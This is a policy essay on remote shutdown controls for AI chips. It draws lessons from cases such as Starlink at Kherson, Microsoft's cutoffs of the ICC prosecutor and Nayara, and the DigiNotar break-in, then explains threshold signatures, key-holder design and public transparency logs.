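In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They hauled some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found they could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. This account comes from a CNN report carried by CTV News, which relied on one unnamed contact. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) gives it some support, reporting that the Swedish firm Väderstad, which made some of the stolen equipment, also said a remote lock had stopped the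 machines from working.

It is less clear who sent the command. The trade publication Farm Equipment said the dealer, Agrotek, sent it, but CNN did not say who sent it or when. CNN's contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts.

John Deere's remote lock kept thieves from using machines stolen from a dealer, but it did not return the machines. Nobody with a legitimate claim had a reason to object to the lock. Supporters of chip off-switches have a similar case in mind, in which smugglers have taken a chip to a place the police cannot reach. The same kind of lock could also be used against a legitimate owner. DW noted that John Deere already faced lawsuits over its control of repairs, and that some critics thought it could disable its vehicles for any reason.

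### Starlink at Kherson

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has connected Ukrainian troops since the first days of Russia's invasion in 2022. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was advancing. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later recaptured the town.

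SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. A few months earlier Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." A signals specialist near the front said the outage lasted several hours, while a drone expert said she and her colleagues lost their connection for several days.

Ukraine had no established way to object. Its officials telephoned the Pentagon, where few people could tell them anything. Poland has bought about half of the Starlink terminals in Ukraine and pays their subscriptions, but this does not give it control of the network, which SpaceX runs.

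The people familiar with the order believed Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, and some senior American officials shared that fear. He may have been trying to prevent a catastrophe, which is also the main reason people give for wanting an emergency off-switch on AI chips. Nobody in Ukraine could challenge his judgement before his staff acted on it.

Ukraine's government then tried to win Musk over. In November 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who had first asked for Starlink, publicly expressed trust in the service. He had little choice. Even in 2025, an industry analyst told Reuters that no existing system could replace Starlink. The owner of a large stock of Nvidia chips might likewise try to stay on good terms with whoever had switched them off.

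In the better-known Crimea case, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. In September 2023, a year after the events, the US Senate Armed Services Committee said it was investigating. Fortune (2023) reported that senators asked why a government official had not made the decision. The Kherson order did not become public until July 2025.

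### Ukraine's list of approved terminals

Russian troops obtained Starlink terminals through third countries. By the end of 2025 they were mounting the terminals on drones that could strike 80 km behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ukraine responded with a "white list" of registered terminals. Under a cabinet resolution described in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026), only those terminals would keep working in the country.

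The resolution was announced on 2 February 2026. Three days later Fedorov, by then defence minister, said the Russian terminals were blocked and Russian forces had suffered a "catastrophe". The Washington Times (2026) reported that Musk also said the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked. Russia's defence ministry claimed that two weeks without Starlink had not affected its drone operations. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate. Russian military bloggers complained of massive outages, according to blue News, and their complaints are stronger evidence because they embarrassed their own side.

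The Starlink whitelist in Ukraine is the nearest thing in the public record to a registry combined with an off-switch. Ukraine's government decided which terminals to list, and SpaceX could disconnect the rest, including smuggled ones, without anyone having to find them. But some Ukrainian troops also had problems because they had been slow to submit lists of privately owned terminals, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. Officials updated the list once a day, and Fedorov told people whose registered terminals were still not working to wait (Ukrinform, *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*). A university that registered its AI chips late could lose a day's computing in the same way, though that would be much less dangerous than losing contact at the front.

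Starlink has also failed by accident. In July 2025 a fault in its software took the service down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed "across the entire front".

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

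Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had in no way stopped its services to the ICC, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement is consistent with the report, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official lost his account.

In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off, according to the transcript of the British Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When an MP suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, he answered, "We did," and added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.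 Its new statement was that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to the disconnection. This leaves unclear who disconnected Khan, although Briefly's summary says Microsoft still maintains that the court decides which users have access.

So a year after the event, with a national parliament asking questions, the public still could not be sure who had used the control.

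The most effective objections came before the sanction took effect. Microsoft told a Dutch senator in an email, *Deskundigenbijeenkomst 26/5* (2025), that the sanction was originally much broader and that the Dutch government had helped narrow it. Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington, and said it could keep serving the court because the final sanction was narrower. The Dutch government continued to press the United States afterwards. It also spoke to Dutch businesses about over-compliance, or cutting off more than the sanctions require, according to a briefing note, CIO Rijk's *Kamervragen betreffende de rol van Microsoft bij Amerikaanse sancties* (2025).

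By September 2026 the International Criminal Court (ICC) had stopped using Microsoft's software because it expected more US sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), suggested that the US administration might see the court as an "institutional pilot", or test case.

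On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. American businesses and banks will have to stop dealing with the court if it does not address US concerns within 180 days, but a temporary licence covers email, web hosting and video calls, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks Washington wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. If he is right, the US government held back in its attempt to cripple the court because it feared that American companies would lose customers.

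### Nayara Energy's eight days

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, Reuters reported. Nayara moved its staff to an Indian email provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Nayara argued that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off.

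Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court had ruled. The lawsuit may have prompted this, but Microsoft had also been talking to the European Union, and it did not explain its decision in detail.

Nayara had several advantages that a company cut off from its AI chips might lack. Its own country had not sanctioned it, a local court could hear its case within days, and it could buy email service from another provider in the meantime.

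### ASML's machines in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of TSMC's lithography machines, had assured officials in the Netherlands that it could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report relied on unnamed sources, and ASML declined to comment. There is no public record of ASML using this ability, so nobody outside the company knows how fast it would work or whether the machines could be restarted. It is also unclear whether the Dutch government would have to approve a shutdown or whether TSMC, which owns the machines, could refuse one.

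Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they constantly need materials, spare parts and software from abroad. The switch may therefore matter mainly because it would deny the machines to an invader sooner.

The report that ASML's machines can be disabled remotely might slightly discourage an invasion, since a government that expects to capture machines that won't work has less to gain. An off-switch could protect AI chips in the same way if a data centre were likely to be captured. An off-switch only has to be believable to have this effect, but ASML's other customers might then also believe that their machines could be disabled.

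### When outsiders used the access

In three other cases, intruders took advantage of access that someone had built into communications equipment, or inserted their own.

Vodafone's telephone exchanges in Greece contained functions meant for lawful phone tapping. From about August 2004 until March 2005, intruders used these functions to listen to more than 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister and several of his ministers. Vodafone had not bought the part of the system that would have let its staff manage such taps. It removed the intruders' software soon after it was discovered, which made the intruders harder to trace. The government told the public in February 2006, and a regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official in 2015, but no court has established who was responsible.

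In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which protect organisations' networks, and immediately released a corrected version. The code could let an outsider take control of a firewall or read encrypted traffic passing through it, and some of it had been there since 2012. Researchers then found that part of the code had altered a component that many cryptographers already suspected of containing a back door for the US National Security Agency. If the suspicion was right, someone had taken over a back door intended for the agency.

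The third case involves the court-ordered wiretaps that a 1994 law requires American telephone companies to make possible. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers had broken into several of these companies. According to the agencies, the hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied information about the wiretaps. American officials link the hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, to the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

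The Greek and American wiretap cases are most relevant to registries, location checks and records of what a chip is doing. An intruder can copy such information for months without the owners noticing, because the chips keep working. An off-switch is harder to misuse unnoticed because the machines stop, so an intruder who controlled one would have good reason to wait for a crisis before using it.

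The Juniper case is closer to the problem of protecting firmware. Customers installed the altered code because it came in Juniper's ordinary software releases. Similarly, a chip that accepts any update signed by its maker would accept one that was altered before signing, even if the maker had kept its signing key secure.

None of the three intrusions is known to have shut down customers' equipment. They make it more plausible that an outsider could gain control of AI chips, but they only weakly support Nvidia's warning that one would stop them all at once.

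### What carries over to AI chips

Private companies held the controls in most of these cases, including some in which a government made the underlying decision.

| Cut-off | Who held the control | Who decided | How fast | Who could object | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol machinery, 2022 | Dealer or manufacturer | Not public | Not public | The dealer, who had no reason to | No report of it |
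| Starlink at Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX | Musk, according to Reuters | Exact time not public | Ukraine, but only afterwards | Yes, after hours or days |
| Starlink white list, 2026 | SpaceX | Ukraine's government and SpaceX | Within about three days of the announcement | Ukrainian users, by registering | For users added to the list |
| Khan's email, 2025 | Microsoft and the ICC | Disputed, but it followed US sanctions | Within about three months of the sanctions | Microsoft and the Dutch government, beforehand | No report of it |
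| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Four days after the sanctions | Nayara, in court | Yes, after eight days |

The cases give less support to the idea that such controls always act within hours. Sending the command probably takes little time, but Microsoft took four days to act against Nayara, and nobody has published the date Khan lost his account. Lawyers and officials presumably spent some of that time deciding what the sanctions required. A signed stop command for AI chips would not remove those delays unless whoever controlled the command was willing to act without consulting others, as Musk apparently was with the people who depended on his network.

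Providers sometimes investigate before they cut off a service. In August 2025 The Guardian published allegations about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services. Microsoft investigated for several weeks, then disabled a set of services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Microsoft thus both investigated the allegations and decided how to act on them.

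AI chips that were shut down remotely would be harder to replace than an email service. Khan and Nayara found other email providers, but Ukraine could not replace Starlink. A company with 20,000 idle chips would be closer to Ukraine's position, since it might wait months for new machines. The ICC took more than a year and a half after the first sanctions to leave Microsoft, even though office software is much easier to change than a cluster.

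The type of switch also matters. Starlink terminals and email accounts don't work without a connection to the company that runs the service, so users cannot avoid a cut-off by disconnecting. This makes both closer to a chip that needs an operating licence than to one that only responds to stop commands.

The largest difference between these cases and a remote shutdown of AI chips is what the holder of the control could gain. Musk did not want Kherson for himself, and Microsoft had no use for Khan's inbox or Nayara's refinery. An AI company or government that disabled a rival's chips might gain a lead in a technology it expected to bring enormous power. None of these cases shows how a holder would act under that temptation. American export controls involve rivalry over AI, but they are not a remote control.

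### The cases nobody reports

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often holders of remote controls abuse them, because nobody counts the requests that were refused or never made. Newspapers report when soldiers lose their connection in battle, but seldom when a company lawyer tells an official that a request has no legal basis, or when an official decides not to make one. SpaceX had more than six million Starlink customers in mid-2025, and most have presumably never had a political dispute with the company. Nvidia has been able to sign updates for its chips for years, and there is no public record of it using them to shut down a customer.

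Abuse can also stay hidden. The Kherson order took nearly three years to become public, and Juniper took about as long to find the code in its firewalls. An unexplained failure may never be reported. When Starlink failed near Kherson, the people who lost their connection could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision at SpaceX in California.

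## Requiring several parties to authorise a command

According to Reuters, Musk could cut off Starlink around Kherson without anyone else's agreement. Threshold authorisation is meant to prevent one person from acting alone. A command is valid only if at least *t* of *n* separate key holders approve it. In a 3 of 5 arrangement, for example, any three of the five key holders can authorise a command.

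### Splitting a secret

One way to require several parties to authorise a command is to split the signing key into shares. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets any *t* holders recover a secret number from their shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone chooses another number at random, here 3, and uses both numbers to define the line 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so the numbers start again at 0 after 10.

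- Holder 1 gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 10.
- Holder 2 gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 13, or 2 on the 11-hour clock.
- Holder 3 gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 16, or 5 on the clock.

The secret is the value at *x* = 0, and any two points are enough to find the line. If holders 2 and 3 combine their points, they see that the value rises by 3 at each step. Going back two steps from holder 2's value of 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. Holders 1 and 2 see a change from 10 to 2, which is −8, or 3 on the clock. Going back one step from 10 also gives 7.

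A single holder cannot narrow down the secret. Holder 1's share of 10 fits a line for every possible secret from 0 to 10, and each is equally likely. To require three holders instead of two, the designer would replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine. The same method works for real keys, which are numbers nearly 80 digits long.

Splitting a key also helps when someone loses part of it. The backup copies that Petrie recommends for the embedded off-switch protect against loss, but each full copy gives a thief another target. Under a 3 of 5 rule, the key would still work if a fire destroyed two shares, and a thief who stole two could not use it.

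### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method is vulnerable when the holders use the key, because whoever runs the computer that combines their shares has the whole key and could keep a copy and sign commands alone. The person who created the shares also knew the key.

Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder signs with its own share, and only the results are combined. To continue the example, suppose that signing a message meant multiplying it by the key. The signature on message 4 would be 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 on the clock. Holder 1 calculates 10 × 4, which gives 7, and holder 2 calculates 2 × 4, which gives 8. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 14 − 8 = 6, which is the correct signature, without anyone reconstructing the key.

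This toy version is not secure, because anyone could divide the signature by the message to find the key. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The holders can also create their shares together, so the full key never exists anywhere.

A simpler alternative gives each holder a separate key and has the device count valid signatures. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses this approach for robot software. It notes that threshold schemes such as FROST produce one signature of constant size but require the holders' computers to exchange messages to create the key and again to sign.

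A single signature would suit the embedded off-switch, since the circuit that checks signatures already takes up most of each security block. But a single signature does not show how many people made it. The chip would equally accept one made jointly by three governments or one made by a person who had secretly kept the whole key. If the chip instead counts separate signatures, outsiders can inspect that rule in its design.

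### Stopping a chip and ending its licence

If stop commands and operating licence renewals each need signatures from *t* of *n* key holders, any *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block either by refusing to sign. Blocking a stop command prevents a shutdown, but blocking a licence renewal causes one.

Under a 4 of 5 rule, four holders must agree to send a stop command, but any two can end a licence by refusing to renew it. A legislature that required four signatures to prevent hasty shutdowns would therefore achieve its aim if the chips ran until they received a stop command, but if they needed a licence to run, any two holders could shut them down.

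To require four refusals before a licence lapses, the legislature would have to let any two of the five holders renew it. Renewing licences automatically unless four holders object would have the same effect. But two lenient holders could then keep a dangerous project running, and a thief would need only two keys to renew a licence.

With five holders, the number of signatures needed to renew a licence and the number of refusals needed to end it add up to six, so raising one lowers the other. Adding holders can raise both. A 4 of 7 arrangement requires four signatures to renew a licence and four refusals to end it.

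Lost shares have the same effect as refusals. If the authority's public number were wired into the chips, as in the embedded design, permanently losing two shares under a 4 of 5 rule would eventually disable every chip for good. The holders could avoid this by issuing a new set of shares as soon as they lost one, while they still had four.

### The odds of abuse and failure

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, by bribery, threats or theft of the key, and a 20 per cent chance of being unavailable when a command is needed. Suppose also that what happens to one holder does not affect the others.

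Under a 3 of 5 rule, an abuser needs to capture at least three holders. There are ten possible groups of three, and the chance of capturing one particular group and nobody else is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081 per cent. The chance of capturing exactly three holders is therefore 0.81 per cent. Adding the chance of capturing four or five brings the total to about 0.9 per cent. The same method gives a 5.8 per cent chance that three or more holders are unavailable, in which case a needed command fails.

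| Signatures required, out of 5 | Abusers can sign a command | A needed command fails | Abusers can end a licence by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 41% |

A single key holder would have a 10 per cent chance of being captured and a 20 per cent chance of being unavailable, so the 3 of 5 rule is better on both counts. Requiring a fourth signature makes a malicious stop command very unlikely, but a genuine one would fail about a quarter of the time. The four-signature rule also gives abusers an 8.1 per cent chance of being able to end licences, nine times the figure for 3 of 5.

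The risk that a holder is unavailable matters most for urgent commands. An official who decides at nine in the evening that chips must stop by midnight has three hours to reach three holders, some of whom may be asleep or on a plane. Licences that last a week give the holders several days to respond.

### When one person controls several holders

The calculation fails if the holders are not independent. Suppose one official appoints three of the five and can make them sign. If the chance that this official abuses the power is 10 per cent, the chance of abuse under the 3 of 5 rule is also 10 per cent, the same as with a single key. If the official appoints only two, the chance is 2.8 per cent, because one more captured holder is enough, and this is about three times the figure for five independent holders.

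Requiring several holders to authorise a command can give less protection if one party has the power to appoint or dismiss them, or if they share a supplier. For example, if three holders store their key shares on the same model of secure hardware, one flaw in it could expose all three shares.

Honest holders may also all make the same mistake. Sastry and colleagues point out that people voting on a training run need to know about it, but its details may be commercially secret or personally sensitive. They suggest that cryptographic proofs might establish some facts without revealing the rest. In an emergency, though, the holders might have only a report from one intelligence agency. If that report was wrong, all five could still sign in good faith, because the arrangement checks whether they agree and not whether the danger is real.

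### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, many of them at allied bases. The United States wanted to prevent an ally's troops or a rogue officer from using the weapons.

The lock checks only the code. Much of the requirement for more than one person comes from a separate military rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, although Sastry and colleagues attribute the requirement to the lock. Together, the lock and the rule protect against thieves, disobedient soldiers and a host country that seizes the weapon. Like an operating licence, the lock prevents use by default, so physically possessing the weapon is not enough to use it.

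Neither protects against the president, who can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or any other official. The people who carry out the order must work together, but their job is to confirm that it is genuine, not to decide whether it is wise. Dividing the keys to AI chips among five officials would leave much the same weakness if all five answered to one president.

People who fear delay may also defeat a lock they are supposed to use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command had for years set a similar lock on Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code. Holders of chip keys could face similar pressure to avoid delay, particularly if a missed licence renewal had once shut down a hospital's computers.

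### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A signing key at the top of the system lets computers check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in secure hardware at two sites in the United States and uses it in a public ceremony about four times a year.

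For each site, seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, who do not work for ICANN, hold credentials for the hardware. At least three must take part before the hardware can sign anything. Seven other people hold shares of the key that unlocks the backup, and recovery requires five of them. ICANN broadcasts each ceremony and publishes the script the participants follow.

This makes it very hard for an employee to copy or misuse the key in secret. But the volunteers only check that the staff follow the procedure. They don't decide which domains exist. The company Verisign signs the system's daily contents with a separate key, which the ceremony approves for about three months at a time, so an official who could get a harmful change through the ordinary process would not need to persuade the volunteers.

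In February 2022 Fedorov, the Ukrainian minister who had asked Musk for Starlink, also asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused within days because it considered itself bound to stay neutral, and the key holders had no part in the decision.

The ceremonies have also been disrupted. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so several entrusted their physical keys to ICANN and watched online while its staff carried out the ceremony. The staff approved nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. These measures kept the system running, but they temporarily gave the staff much of the control that the volunteers were supposed to share.

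A similar ceremony could work for changing the rules that chips enforce, which might happen a few times a year, but it would be far too slow for an urgent order. Approving many months of licences in advance would keep chips running if the holders could not meet, but it would delay any shutdown by the same number of months.

### What chip designers have proposed

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum so that someone who steals one key cannot issue unlimited licences. It also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from any one theft. Neither measure would stop the rightful key holders from refusing a licence for political reasons.

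*Governable AI* (2025) describes a module that enforces rules on an AI system and accepts new ones only if *M* of *N* authorised people sign them. The paper suggests that a parliament could vote this way. If a parliament of 101 members required only a simple majority, a governing party with 51 loyal members could change the rules alone. Protecting the opposition would require a higher threshold.

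*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG report, goes furthest by proposing different thresholds for changing the rules and for keeping the chips running. A small group of major states, called approvers, would all have to sign any new rules. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months unless a majority of the approvers extended it. One state could therefore block a change, but could not shut down every chip by refusing to sign an extension.

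With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could still threaten to let everyone's chips stop unless the third met their demands. Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this threat, but after all three had signed stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in its own data centres. The paper suggests keeping each approver's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting documents. It leaves the details to further research.

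Unanimity would also let a state that had found a way to bypass the controls block the repair by refusing to sign it, and so remain the only state free of the rules. A lower threshold would let the other states fix the flaw without its consent, but it would also let them impose rules aimed at an innocent state, for example by slowing a type of chip that it used more than anyone else.

The paper predicts that major states will demand enough votes to block such rules on their own. It puts this number at *n* − *k* when a change needs *k* of *n* votes, but that is one too few. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a state with one vote could not block a change backed by the other four, so it would need two.

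### Who should hold the keys

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) treat whoever holds the signing key as having authority. They propose that people affected by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, should periodically decide whether it may keep running. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency. The scheme adds up the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than a few large ones worth the same amount.

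In their example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 6² = 36. The supporters win, although they contributed only 20 in all. The agent then receives a signed licence for a limited amount of compute.

However, the chip checks only the signature on the licence, not the votes, so it would run even if the key's custodian ignored the result and signed anyway. Chandra and colleagues conclude that whoever holds the key is the governing authority. They mention three possible custodians: a group of representatives with a threshold rule, a regulator, and an escrow agent (a neutral party that holds something on behalf of others).

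They also want a decision to halt an agent to start a review with due process rather than shut the agent down instantly. Their voting scheme is not meant for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where an outside safety limit would override the vote. So the scheme does not settle who should hold a key for the emergencies that off-switches are mostly intended for.

Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing control among government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. For stop commands within one country, whether each party could safely refuse the head of government matters more than what type of institution it is. A regulator whom the head of government can dismiss might not be able to refuse. A judge with a permanent post, an official chosen by the opposition in the legislature, or an allied government would find it easier. An ally might have its own reasons to sign or refuse,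 but the head of government could not arrest its officials for defying an order.

A competing AI developer would be a poor choice to hold a key for approving licences, because it could gain by refusing them to a rival. The chip's owner would also be a poor choice, because it would approve every renewal. If two of five keyholders had to sign, the owner would need only one other signature.

*International Security Applications* expects the approvers in a treaty to be powerful states. It suggests that smaller countries could act together as one approver, and that multinational companies might be strong enough to bargain for a vote. A larger and more varied group would make abuse harder but would be slower to agree. If every approver had to consent to a new rule, the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be.

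Holders would also have little chance to consider each routine licence. If each holder's software had to sign two billion a day, as in the earlier estimate, the holder would make a decision only when removing a company from the approved list. The keys would have to be on computers that were always running, where they would be easier to steal than if they were kept in a safe. Holders could reduce this risk by keeping a separate key offline for changes to the rules.

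### The chipmaker's update key

As with Petrie's firmware licence, whoever controls the chipmaker's update key can override the licensing authority, even if several parties share that authority. If a chip's firmware required licences from four of five governments, an update could lower the threshold to one, remove the licence check or add a new stop command.

Carmakers already depend heavily on this kind of key. As *Automotive HSMs* (2026) explains, a manufacturer typically keeps a root key that authorises other keys, which sign the software for its cars. A thief who gained control of the signing keys could send harmful but validly signed software to many vehicles. AI chips face a similar danger, which could also come from a government that orders the chipmaker to sign.

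The embedded off-switch does not let updates change whose licences the chip accepts, but an altered update could still deny the owner the use of the chip without any key holder agreeing. A small processor on the chip might have to carry each licence to the security blocks. The design does not need to trust this processor, because it cannot forge a licence. But an altered update could prevent it from delivering one, and the chip would then stop working.

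FlexHEG could put updates under the same shared control as the rules. In the scheme for several approvers, the factory would install their public keys in the guarantee processor, which would then reject any update they had not all signed. This would stop the chipmaker from changing the rules alone. But if the AI chip beside the guarantee processor still accepted the chipmaker's own updates, the chipmaker could disable that chip without touching the processor.

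*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to make owners install updates. Each licence would state the oldest firmware version that the chip could use, and a chip running an older version would stop working. The owner could no longer refuse a suspicious update and keep using the chip. If one party controlled both the licences and the updates, it could write new rules and force every owner to accept them.

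Requiring signatures from both the chipmaker and a quorum would prevent either from making changes alone. It would also slow urgent security repairs, and a chipmaker that refused to sign could leave a dangerous flaw in place. If updates were compulsory, its refusal could eventually stop the chips from running. Letting a majority of the other signatories extend the current version would keep the chips running but not repair the flaw.

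The factory could also defeat the arrangement by adding an extra public number to the chips and keeping the matching signing key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. If the extra number was in the wiring, the same change would probably appear throughout a production run, so a small sample might reveal it. Inspectors would have to find it before the chips went on sale, because no later update could remove it.

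## Public logs of shutdown commands

Even if three of five key holders must approve a shutdown, people outside the group may never learn that it was approved. The order to cut Starlink around Kherson took nearly three years to become public, and it is still unclear who disconnected Karim Khan's email. Such actions could be harder to hide if they were recorded in a transparency log, a public, append-only record whose structure lets anyone detect later changes.

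### How a log reveals tampering

The log's operator runs each entry through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one letter of the entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

A Merkle tree condenses all the hashes into one. Suppose a log contains eight shutdown commands. The operator joins the hashes of commands 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same with 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Two more rounds of pairing and hashing leave a single hash, the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

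```
                    root
            /                  \
         1–4                    5–8
       /     \                /     \
    1–2       3–4          5–6       7–8
    / \       / \          / \       / \
   1   2     3   4        5   6     7   8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular command is in the log. For command 3, the operator supplies the hashes of command 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. A journalist with a copy of command 3 hashes it, combines the result with the hash of command 4, then with the other two hashes in turn, and should arrive at the published root. The journalist does not need to see any other command.

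Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2<sup>20</sup> entries (just over a million) needs 20 hashes. The most widely used hash function produces 32-byte hashes, which makes the proof 640 bytes, about as long as a paragraph of text.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has added to the log without changing earlier entries. Suppose the journalist saved the root when the log had only four commands, which is the hash marked 1–4 in the diagram. The operator now supplies the hash marked 5–8, and the journalist checks that the two combine to give the new root. If the operator had altered command 2, they would not. Most consistency proofs need more than one hash, but under the limit in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

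Neither proof shows that an entry is true. An official could log a false reason for a shutdown, but could not replace it with a better one later.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

Certificate Transparency uses public logs to expose false website certificates. A certificate lets a website prove its identity to a browser. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority on its list, so a single careless or dishonest authority can help an impostor pose as almost any website.

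In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July began issuing false certificates. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), identified 531 of them. Someone used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. But its records did not contain the Google certificate used in the attack, according to Fox-IT's interim report, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*. The certificate remained valid until 29 August. The first known public mention of it was a forum post by a user in Iran whose browser had shown a warning. The company went bankrupt, and ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a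 paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised it for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

DigiNotar kept logs, but mostly on servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. If an authority kept the only record of its shutdown commands, investigators would face the same problem, whether an intruder or the authority's own staff had altered the record.

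A certificate authority can also issue a false certificate without being hacked. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* quoted researchers who found certificate authorities under the jurisdiction of about 50 countries, any of which might force an authority to issue false certificates. A government could similarly force a chipmaker to sign a shutdown command. Because the signature would be genuine, outsiders would have a chance to notice the command only if it were recorded in a public log.

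### How browsers enforce logging

DigiNotar's failure helped prompt Google engineers to develop Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several public logs, run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates from public authorities unless they have timestamps from at least two logs, and Firefox adopted a similar rule in 2025. An authority that skips the logs therefore produces certificates that hardly anyone can use.

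In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Chrome already required authorities to log certificates of this type. Symantec said its staff had created the certificate during testing, and it counted 23 such test certificates in its first audit. Google's staff searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for 76 existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered.

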